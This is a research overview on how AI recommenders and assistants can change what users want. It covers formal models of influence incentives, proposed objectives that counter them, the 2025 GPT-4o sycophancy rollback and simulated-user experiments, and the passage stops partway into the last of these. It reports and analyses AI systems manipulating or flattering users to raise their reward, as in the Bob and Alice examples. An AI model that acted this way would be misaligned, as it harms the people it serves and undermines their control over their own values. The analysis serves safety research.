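# How AI systems change what people want, and when that would corrupt a civilisation's values

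## What it means for an AI system to change what people want

AI recommender systems choose much of what people watch and read by selecting and ordering the posts, videos or products each user sees. A growing number of people also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT for advice. Developers build both kinds of system to serve what people want, but both can also change what people want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, worry that a person's tastes could shift toward whatever a system can easily supply and, on a larger scale, that the values of a whole civilisation could be corrupted.

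*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving one person. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than steady encouragement to eat better. The assistant would then score best by soothing her and supporting the habit she wanted help breaking. Alice would end up sincerely satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

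Nothing in the story malfunctions. The assistant succeeded if its job was to leave Alice satisfied, but failed if it was supposed to do what she first asked. Neither standard is obviously right. People sensibly drop bad resolutions, and an assistant that held Alice for ever to an instruction from one frightened week would be a poor assistant too. Carroll and colleagues build mathematical models in which a person's way of scoring outcomes can change, and even there they find no neat answer to whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

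### Beliefs, preferences and values

The change in Alice could be to a belief, a preference or a value. A belief is a view about how the world is, such as that fried food will make her ill. A preference is a ranking of options, such as the burger over the salad, that shows in a person's choices or statements and can change quickly. A value is a lasting principle for judging many different options, such as that her health is worth some sacrifice.

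The line between belief and the other two follows a distinction from psychology. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates mental states that describe the world from those that concern how it ought to be. It then defines preference very broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preference more narrowly, as a comparison of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The narrower sense makes it easier to tell whether a preference has changed, because a ranking either reverses or stays as it was.

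Alice's choice of dinner could have changed in any of these three ways. The assistant may have convinced her that her test results were nothing to fear. In that case her belief changed but she cares about her health as much as before, and an honest conversation with a doctor might restore her old choice. Or she may know the risks as well as ever but have grown fond of burgers after eating them for a year, which is a change of preference. Or she may have stopped thinking that health deserves much effort, which is a change of value and would show in how she sleeps and exercises as well as in what she eats.

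People also have preferences about their own preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes he didn't. They argue that these second-order wishes are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what a person wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness can change both. If they are right, evidence that a system changed what people click on is weak evidence that it changed what people value.

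The usual training methods blur these distinctions. Reward learning, which infers what a person wants from her feedback, also picks up her moods, mistakes and false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues note that such a method could infer from an unskilled chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises approaches that treat preferences as the basic material of alignment, which it calls "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises developers for using preferences in place of values and then treating those preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

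### Why clicks and ratings cannot settle the matter

An AI system satisfies a preference when it brings a person something she already wanted. It changes a preference when she comes to rank her options differently, perhaps placing what the system had to offer higher than before. The same metric can rise in both cases.

In January, a user watches 30 of every 100 videos a recommender shows her, and in June she watches 60. Ashton and Franklin list the possible explanations: the system has learned about her, she has changed, or the system has taught her to behave in ways that raise its score. Her viewing record looks the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what she would have wanted in June if she had never used the recommender. Carroll and colleagues define influence by this comparison between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it. Her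 viewing record can't provide the comparison, though a control group sometimes can. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that developers can't treat satisfying a user's expressed preferences as proof of respecting her, because a system could produce the same satisfaction by shaping what she wants.

One might hope to do better by asking people. Economists speak of revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when someone asks. Both have known faults. Behaviour depends on which options were on offer, and it includes impulses the person regrets. Answers depend on the wording of the question and on the person's honesty. The two also disagree, often enough to matter:

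- Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. The participants said that they wanted high-quality news and then often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Kim and colleagues had screened out people who showed no such gap, so the interviews reveal what the gap is like and leave open how common it is.
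- Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a larger study, in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely than congenial ones to get a boost into the algorithmic feed. People reply to what angers them, and the ranking treats a reply as interest.
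- Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a figure from inside a platform. When Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests, its earlier rules for guessing those interests turned out to have a precision of 48.3 percent. In other words, more than half of the videos that the rules marked as a match were not one by the viewers' own account.

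These findings show that engagement (measured use such as clicks, viewing time and replies) is a poor guide to what people endorse. They do not show that anyone's preferences have changed, since a person can keep clicking on things she disapproves of without ever coming to approve of them. Better surveys would not settle this either, because a survey records what someone wants on the day she answers it. If a feed has already altered her interests, she will truthfully report the altered ones.

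### How developers train recommenders and assistants

X offers an unusually open view of a working recommender. It published the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) records, and X (2026) updated the documentation in May. The system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A model then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for every candidate, the probability of each of fifteen or so actions, among them liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, and blocking its author. A formula turns the predictions into one score:

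score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and shares have positive weights, blocks and reports have negative ones, and the posts with the highest scores go into the feed after some further adjustments. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A pleasant post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.2. A provocative post with a 4 percent chance of a like, a 5 percent chance of a reply and a 0.2 percent chance of a block scores 0.44, so it ranks above the pleasant one.

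The system adds the user's reactions to that feed to her history and bases its next predictions on the updated history. Its choices therefore help produce the data it uses for later choices, even though the formula has no term for what she will want next month. Some other recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. If the reward is engagement, a change in the user's tastes that increases engagement twenty videos later can raise that total. Meta has taken a different step and adds predictions of survey answers to its ranking, which still counts watch time and likes. Precision rose to 63.2 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent in a test on more than ten million users.

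Assistants go through more stages of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, while others track what people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers use those predictions to train the assistant. Developers may also use feedback from the public, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply.

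In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal from those buttons, along with several other changes, to the training of its GPT-4o model. The resulting version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

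The episode is good evidence that user approval can reward agreeable answers at the expense of good ones, but weaker evidence that AI systems change what people want. Most people already enjoy agreement, so a flattering reply can get a thumbs-up without changing the user's tastes. Showing that a system changed what Alice wants, rather than just pleased her, would require separate evidence.

### Three routes of influence

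An AI system can come to influence people because someone wants it to, because training rewards influence that nobody asked for, or as a side effect that nothing rewards.

Deliberate influence is the simplest kind. A campaign can instruct an assistant to argue for its candidate, and a shop can train a recommender to increase purchases. Carroll and colleagues observe that this takes no special technique, because a developer only has to reward the outcome she wants. Sometimes the user wants to be influenced too, as when someone uses a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot in order to change.

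Alice's assistant is an example of unrequested reward. Its developer asked for satisfaction and never mentioned her attitude to food, but changing that attitude was the easiest way to make her satisfied. In the same way, an assistant can come to flatter the people who rate its answers, sound more authoritative than it should, or leave out an inconvenient fact.

An AI system can also change what people want when the change does nothing to raise its training score. Franklin and colleagues collect evidence that behaviour often comes before preference, and that people tend to prefer what they find easy. Someone who has an assistant draft his letters for a year may come to like its style. This influence has no aim, but it can still push many people's tastes in the same direction, because the same model drafts letters for all of them.

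The routes call for different remedies. A rule against covert persuasion by campaigns would not help Alice, and a better reward function, the rule that scores outcomes in training, would not stop a letter-writer's taste from drifting. Carroll and colleagues consider it much harder to build a system that avoids unwanted influence than one that influences people in a chosen way. The routes also call for different evidence. When researchers instruct an assistant to change people's minds and it succeeds, the result shows what it can do on request. Its effect on people who only ask it for a recipe may be larger or smaller.

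### From one user to a civilisation

Alice's dinner is a long way from the corruption of a civilisation's values. To get from one to the other, an argument has to establish five claims:

1. Training rewards AI systems for shifting users' preferences, or the systems shift them anyway.
2. Real users do shift, and not only the simulated users in computer experiments.
3. The shifts last, and reach people's values as well as their passing preferences.
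4. The shifts add up across a population.
5. The result is bad and hard to reverse.

Each claim can be false while the others are true, and the later sections test them separately. A recommender might benefit greatly from changing its users but be unable to change them. An opinion may change and then revert within days. If half of a population shifts one way and half shifts the other way by the same amount, the average stays the same, although the two halves may get on worse. The first claim is the easiest to meet because it can be true in either of two ways.

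The fifth has two parts, which need different support. Values have always changed, and this change, neutrally called value drift, includes the spread of ideas that most people now regard as moral progress. Calling a particular drift corruption therefore requires a test of whether it is bad. The test could be how the change came about (whether it was legitimate, in philosophers' terms), whether people would endorse it, or what it leads to. A bad change that the next generation undoes is a familiar kind of misfortune, but losing a good future requires something closer to lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

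An argument that depends on five claims all being true is less likely to be right than it seems. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument about 17 percent. Even proving one of the claims would raise that only to 24 percent. But a 17 percent chance that a civilisation's values go bad and stay bad would be alarming, so the argument can deserve attention well before anyone shows that it is probably right.

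## Formal models of the incentive to change preferences

### Russell's argument about predictable users

The best-known argument that training rewards AI systems for changing people comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell considers a social media algorithm trained to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, he writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to learn what she likes and show her that. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes him as saying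 that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind.

In a hypothetical example, a reader clicks on 20 percent of posts about each of five topics, so the system gets 20 clicks per hundred posts whatever it shows her. After months of posts about one topic, she clicks on 40 percent of those and 5 percent of everything else. The system can now show her only that topic and get 40 clicks per hundred posts, twice as many as before, even though her average interest across the five topics has fallen from 20 to 12 percent.

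A platform that sells clicks gains when a reader is very likely to click on something the system can easily supply. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a reader who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. The remark about political extremes is a separate empirical claim, and the argument doesn't depend on it. If moderates clicked more reliably, the system would gain from making people moderate.

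Russell's version doesn't specify how far ahead the system counts clicks, or whether it matters what the reader would think of the change. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, built a model that makes both explicit.

### A decision process in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state that follows. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function R never changes, so the model cannot represent a person whose preferences change.

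Carroll and colleagues make room for her with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ is the set of her possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ takes in everything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
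- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a in state s while she is in θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step as she would judge it in cognitive state θ.

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and it can be good by one of her reward functions and bad by another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all her reward functions. Someone then has to decide which of them should count before any policy can be called best.

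To make their definition of influence exact, they compare each policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state may take:

P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | π_noop)

An influence incentive exists if and only if every optimal policy leaves the person different from how she would otherwise have been.

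### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

The simplest example has one state of the world, two actions and a user called Bob. The system can push conspiracy content at Bob or do nothing. Pushing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates pushing the content at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates pushing the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

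Suppose the developer adds up Bob's reactions as they come, so that the Bob of each moment judges what happens at that moment. This is the real-time reward objective:

U = Σ R_θ(t)(s, a, s′), summed over the H steps, where θ(t) is his cognitive state at step t

The first push meets the original Bob and costs 100 points. Every later push meets the changed Bob and earns 100.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Push at every step |
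|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over N steps, pushing Bob toward conspiracy theories yields a reward of 100N − 200, while leaving him alone yields 10N. Pushing therefore yields the higher reward when N is at least 3, and the best policy then always turns him into a conspiracy theorist. At the start, Bob objects both to being converted and to being shown conspiracy content even after a conversion.

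One could defend the policy by arguing that, if the later Bob is sincerely delighted, his years of enjoyment outweigh one bad moment. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding up the scores this way assumes a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. The original Bob can't protect himself by lowering his score to −1,000 or −10,000, because the later Bob could raise his own in return, and the escalation would never end.

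They also construct a case that is harder to defend. In her original state, a person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In her changed state, she gives 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, by the same 5 points. Yet leaving her alone for two steps earns the system 10 points, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. Over longer periods, the best policy influences her at every step but the last. The system gains from influencing her because she then gives more points for both actions.

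An ordinary Markov decision process could treat Bob's tastes as part of the state of the world, without the new machinery, but the developer would still have to choose which version of Bob supplies the judgment used in the reward. The obvious choice is Bob as he is at the time, which gives the real-time objective again.

### When influence pays in general

The numbers in Bob's example are invented, and the answer depends on them. If Bob still hated the content after being converted, the system would never gain by pushing it. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues covers a broader class of cases, in which the system must eventually gain from influence.

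The theorem covers a person with two cognitive states, an original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. Actions have certain effects, the system can reach a situation in which one particular action changes her, and she can't change back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s with the person in θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the change. The condition is that some policy π exists for which

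r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never change her, and ε is a positive number. In words, the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn per step from the original one. When that is so, there is a horizon beyond which every optimal policy changes her.

The proof compares a one-off loss with a continuing gain. The system reaches the point of influence in a finite number of steps and can lose only a finite number of points on the way. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, so the total gain must eventually exceed the loss, however large the loss was. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the same reasoning applies. Relative to a steady 100 points per step, pushing him loses 200 points once and gains 90 per step over leaving him alone.

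The theorem makes Russell's argument precise and also shows how much it assumes. It sets no limit on how long the horizon must be before changing the person increases total reward. If the changed person is only slightly more rewarding and making the change sacrifices a lot of reward, the horizon might be millions of steps, and no developer trains a recommender to optimise over that many. The condition also compares the most reward a system could get from the person before and after the change, which nobody has measured for a real user.

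### Longer and shorter horizons

An obvious precaution is to keep the system's horizon short. A system optimised only for the next click has no incentive to change a user's preferences so that they click more later. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works, and Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three different effects of lengthening the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes at least twenty steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to manipulate her into a new taste, a system that trains on ten-step episodes can't do either. A longer horizon also gives slow influence time to make up for the reward it loses at first, as happened with Bob at the third step. Both effects are reasons to keep the horizon short.

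The remaining effect is that a recommender with a longer horizon takes later losses of reward into account. Clickbait is the standard example. In the model, a recommender can show either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher immediate reward, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows a normal user clickbait, while one that looks further ahead and replans at each step shows the same user ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

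Lengthening the horizon can have opposing effects in one product. It may stop a recommender from promoting clickbait but also enable it to use habit-forming sequences. The incentive for a single kind of influence can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence is the best strategy only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

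It is not always clear how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube picked videos greedily, one at a time, but it picked the ones with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, which depends on the recommendations still to come. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the same behaviour as one that plans over the entire session. In that case, the system's effective horizon is the period its metric covers.

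### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

If no horizon is safe, perhaps the objective should change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in which of a person's reward functions they count. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, a reluctant poet whose case follows.

| Objective | What it rewards | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
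|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Approval at each step by the person as she then is | Pushed | Left alone | Pays for making her easier to please |
| Final | Approval of the whole course by the person at the end | Pushed | Pushed | Ignores every earlier self, so any change that ends in approval will do |
| Initial | Approval by the person at the start | Left alone | Pushed | Can freeze her starting preferences, or change them in the course of serving them |
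| Natural-shifts | Approval at each step by the person she would have become without the system | Left alone | Pushed | Gives up on improving her natural course and can still disturb it |
| Constrained | Real-time approval, using only policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Left alone | Left alone | Forbids welcome change too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Approval of the next step alone | Left alone | Pushed | Still rewards instant influence such as clickbait, and makes a less capable system |
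| Privileged | Approval by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | The designer must know which is correct, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Improvement on inaction by every reward function she could come to have | Left alone | Left alone | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use, though only under simplifying assumptions. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, because each click records the user's reaction at that moment. RLHF looks more like final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. RLHF is also myopic if training treats each answer separately. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then optimises for them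 over many steps is using something like initial reward.

Under the initial reward objective, a system is judged only by the preferences a person had before they met, yet it can still gain by changing her. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate the life.

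A life of poetry scores higher than a life without it under Derek's initial preferences, so the best policy is to encourage him to become a poet. Once he is a poet, his preferences turn against poetry, and he would rate his situation −10 at every step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the objective still uses his initial preferences. The objective doesn't reward the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he asked for. The natural-shifts objective does no better, because Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones.

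Optimising for initial reward can also do the opposite and prevent someone's preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the policy that maximises initial reward keeps him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would push him back despite his protests. Recording his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

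ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it starts from the thought that people sometimes want a system to change them. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from θ. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but they and the present Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career.

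Such agreement is rare in the examples. Inaction always passes the test, and any other action fails if even one self disagrees. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for this, arguing that in real settings it would probably often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede the point, and suggest that where only inaction passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

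### The same numbers, a different verdict

Carroll and colleagues argue that adding a ninth objective would not help, because no formula of this kind can get every case right. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is energised, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and she approves even of nudges given while she is tired.

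These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the states, actions and transitions. Any formula that uses only these quantities must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the recommender to convert Bob. If they are right, the relevant difference between the cases is something the mathematics does not include.

A designer could complete the description by adding the missing facts about Bob and Diana, but he would then be making the moral judgment himself. A feed that touches on people's hobbies, holidays and politics would require an enormous number of such judgments. Even Diana's case is unsettled, because a tired person may have every right to be left alone. Philosophical tests of legitimate change are attempts to supply these judgments.

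### Cutting the path from influence to reward

A different approach tries to remove the system's reward for changing a person, without ranking her possible selves. It relies on causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and colleagues use in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Such a diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its score (the "utility") and other relevant facts, with arrows from causes to effects. For a recommender, arrows run from the posts it shows to the user's later opinions, and from those opinions to her clicks.

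A system has an instrumental control incentive over some fact X if controlling X is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if it contains a directed path

decision → X → utility

The user's opinions lie on such a path. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), describes the two links this depends on: the posts affect her opinions, and her changed opinions affect the score. Platforms can hardly break the first link, but they could break the second. The developer could reward the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of her actual clicks. Changing her opinions would then no longer raise the score, but finding posts that suit her original opinions still would.

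Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A path-specific objective scores an action by its effects on the reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate part. The developer calculates this score by working out what reward the action would produce if the delicate part followed the course it would have taken under some default action.

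They illustrate the idea with a robot that has to reach some ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes him in and earns 10. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person stayed where he was. On that assumption the short route earns nothing, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot does use the short route. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world, but has no incentive to cause them. It scores lower than the ordinary robot, which is appropriate because the original reward ignored the harm to the person.

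In a simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues had assumed that users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their tastes somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed users the same topics more often. The method is safe only where the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but think stability is hard to prove. The Alignment Forum discussion *Counterfactual control incentives* includes the same warning about the predicted-clicks design, which keeps the arrow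 from posts to opinions.

That design may also fail to remove the incentive, depending on where the user model came from, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains. Platforms commonly build such models from past clicks. A change in how people react to posts would then change the model's predictions, and so the score. The link that the developer meant to cut may therefore remain inside the model.

Every method of this kind also needs a default to measure against, and it is hard to say what counts as inaction for a recommender. It could show an empty page, the newest posts first, or a random selection. The main version of Farquhar and colleagues' method uses random recommendations, as does an earlier method that penalises predicted shifts in preferences. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of default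 determines what counts as influence. If a feed makes people slightly angrier than a random feed would, but calmer than a newest-first feed would, it is harmful measured against the random feed and beneficial measured against the newest-first one.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin object that causal methods treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gets him to like them has changed his preferences in a way he wanted. They argue that no causal diagram can distinguish this from manipulation, so a system needs information about these second-order wishes, or meta-preferences.

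A person may have preferences about her current tastes, as with a guilty pleasure, or about the tastes she would like to have in future. She may also care how her tastes change. Learning to love opera by taking a course is different from learning to love it because an app hid everything else, even if she ends up at the same performances. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that recommenders seek consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred and let her reject any she doesn't recognise.

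They acknowledge a gap in the proposal. A system that must respect meta-preferences could change those first, and would then have permission to change other preferences. How easily it could do so is unknown. If meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, as they claim earlier, that offers some protection, but a system with years to work might be able to change them gradually.

The DR-MDP can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions judge actions and have no way to judge a move from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this among its limitations. *Constructive Alignment* tries to fill the gap by writing meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it pursues the user's well-being. One of them is an influence budget:

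Σ d(E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)]) ≤ B

Here E_π[θ(t)] is the person's expected preference state at time t under the system's policy, E_π₀[θ(t)] is the same expectation under a baseline policy π₀, d measures the distance between them, and B is the budget, the maximum total distance allowed over all steps. A separate cap limits the distance at any one step. For a teaching program, the baseline might be a human tutor, so that only influence beyond a tutor's would count against the budget.

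The paper leaves B, d and π₀ for others to choose and calls these choices partly normative. It acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline suits someone whose existing course is harmless but fails someone with an addiction. The formula also has a loophole. It compares expected states, so if a system pushed a user left or right on a coin toss, the average could stay the same and the formula would count no change. Another of the paper's limits requires that the person not regret what happened when she looks back at the end, but by then the system has had the most time to shape her judgment. Alice's case would meet this requirement because she is content with her fast food.

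### Drift without an incentive

Preferences can also drift when nothing in the training rewards the system for changing them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies the contextual bandit, a common kind of recommender that learns from a user's reaction after each recommendation. It is designed on the assumption that the user's tastes are fixed and only need to be discovered. In the paper's model that assumption is false, because recommendations shift the user's tastes towards what is recommended.

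A recommender can change a listener's preferences to match its mistaken estimate of them. In an invented example, a listener enjoys folk songs 55 percent of the time and jazz songs 50 percent. By luck she enjoys the first few jazz songs, so the recommender infers that she prefers jazz and plays it nine times out of ten. If each song raises her liking for its genre by one percentage point, then after ten songs she enjoys jazz 59 percent of the time and folk 56 percent. She now does prefer jazz, so the recommender has no error to correct.

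Lankireddy and colleagues analyse the process by replacing the random sequence of recommendations and reactions with differential equations that describe its average long-run behaviour. The outcome depends heavily on how the recommender balances exploration (trying items to learn about users) against exploitation (showing users what it predicts they will like). Recommenders that exploit more can polarise users' preferences and produce filter bubbles, in which people see and want an ever narrower range of items. Under other conditions, the recommender learns the population's preferences correctly despite its false assumption. More exploration thus offers some protection against this drift, but it also means showing people more things they don't currently want.

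Research groups define these incentives differently. The bandit has no incentive to control anyone's tastes under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it treats those tastes as fixed. Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly, to include side effects that every best-scoring policy produces. Their example is a system that scores points only for behaving randomly. It has nothing to gain from the user, but if random behaviour reliably changes her, it has an influence incentive under their definition. They chose the wider definition because Farquhar and colleagues' simulated users still drifted after the narrower incentive was removed.

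These results are only as reliable as their assumptions about people. Lankireddy and colleagues assume that recommendations attract users, whereas other researchers model users who move towards items they find agreeable and reject the rest. Most such models also treat the user as passive. *Reactive Users vs. Recommendation Systems* (2025) instead asks whether people could limit a recommender's influence by adapting what they consume, as when a listener who notices that she hears only jazz puts on a folk record.

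### From incentive to behaviour

An influence incentive is a property of the best-scoring policies, and a real system may never find one of them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly argue that a causal diagram can rule out the instrumental goal of changing a user but can't establish that the goal exists, only that it is possible. For the goal to exist, the system must be able to change the user in a way that raises its expected reward. Carroll and colleagues likewise leave open whether recommenders now in use discover harmful long-term strategies. Platforms often filter and reorder recommendations to add variety, and users' circumstances keep changing. Both may weaken the effect of whatever a system has learned.

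Bob's example shows why a system can have difficulty discovering that conversion raises its total. After one push the system is 110 points behind where it would be if it had left him alone, and after two it is still 20 points behind. Stopping after the first push makes matters worse, because the converted Bob scores being left alone at −100. Only a system that persists through the losses, or can predict what follows them, reaches the third step and learns that it comes out ahead. Clickbait has no such barrier, because the first attempt scores higher than the news would have.

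## Experiments that train AI systems on simulated users

Bob's example doesn't show whether any training method would get past the early losses and find the more profitable policy. To test this, researchers can write a program that simulates a user, give it preferences that change in response to what the system does, and reward the system for the program's clicks or ratings. Unlike a platform, they can read the user's preferences directly. They can also repeat the training with simulated users whose preferences never change and see whether the system behaves differently.

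The weakness of this method is that the experimenters have to decide how the simulated users react. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, for example, assumes rather than shows that users grow fonder of whatever they see. Experimenters can still discover whether training leads the system to exploit this drift in preferences, and whether precautions stop it.

### Early experiments with recommenders

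Training a system to pursue only near-term reward should remove its incentive to change people for the sake of later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this precaution can fail because of a seemingly unrelated choice of training method. In one of the paper's simplest tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point at the next step, so it stands in for any action that gives up some reward now for more later, such as changing what a user wants. Because the program's only goal is its present reward, it should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

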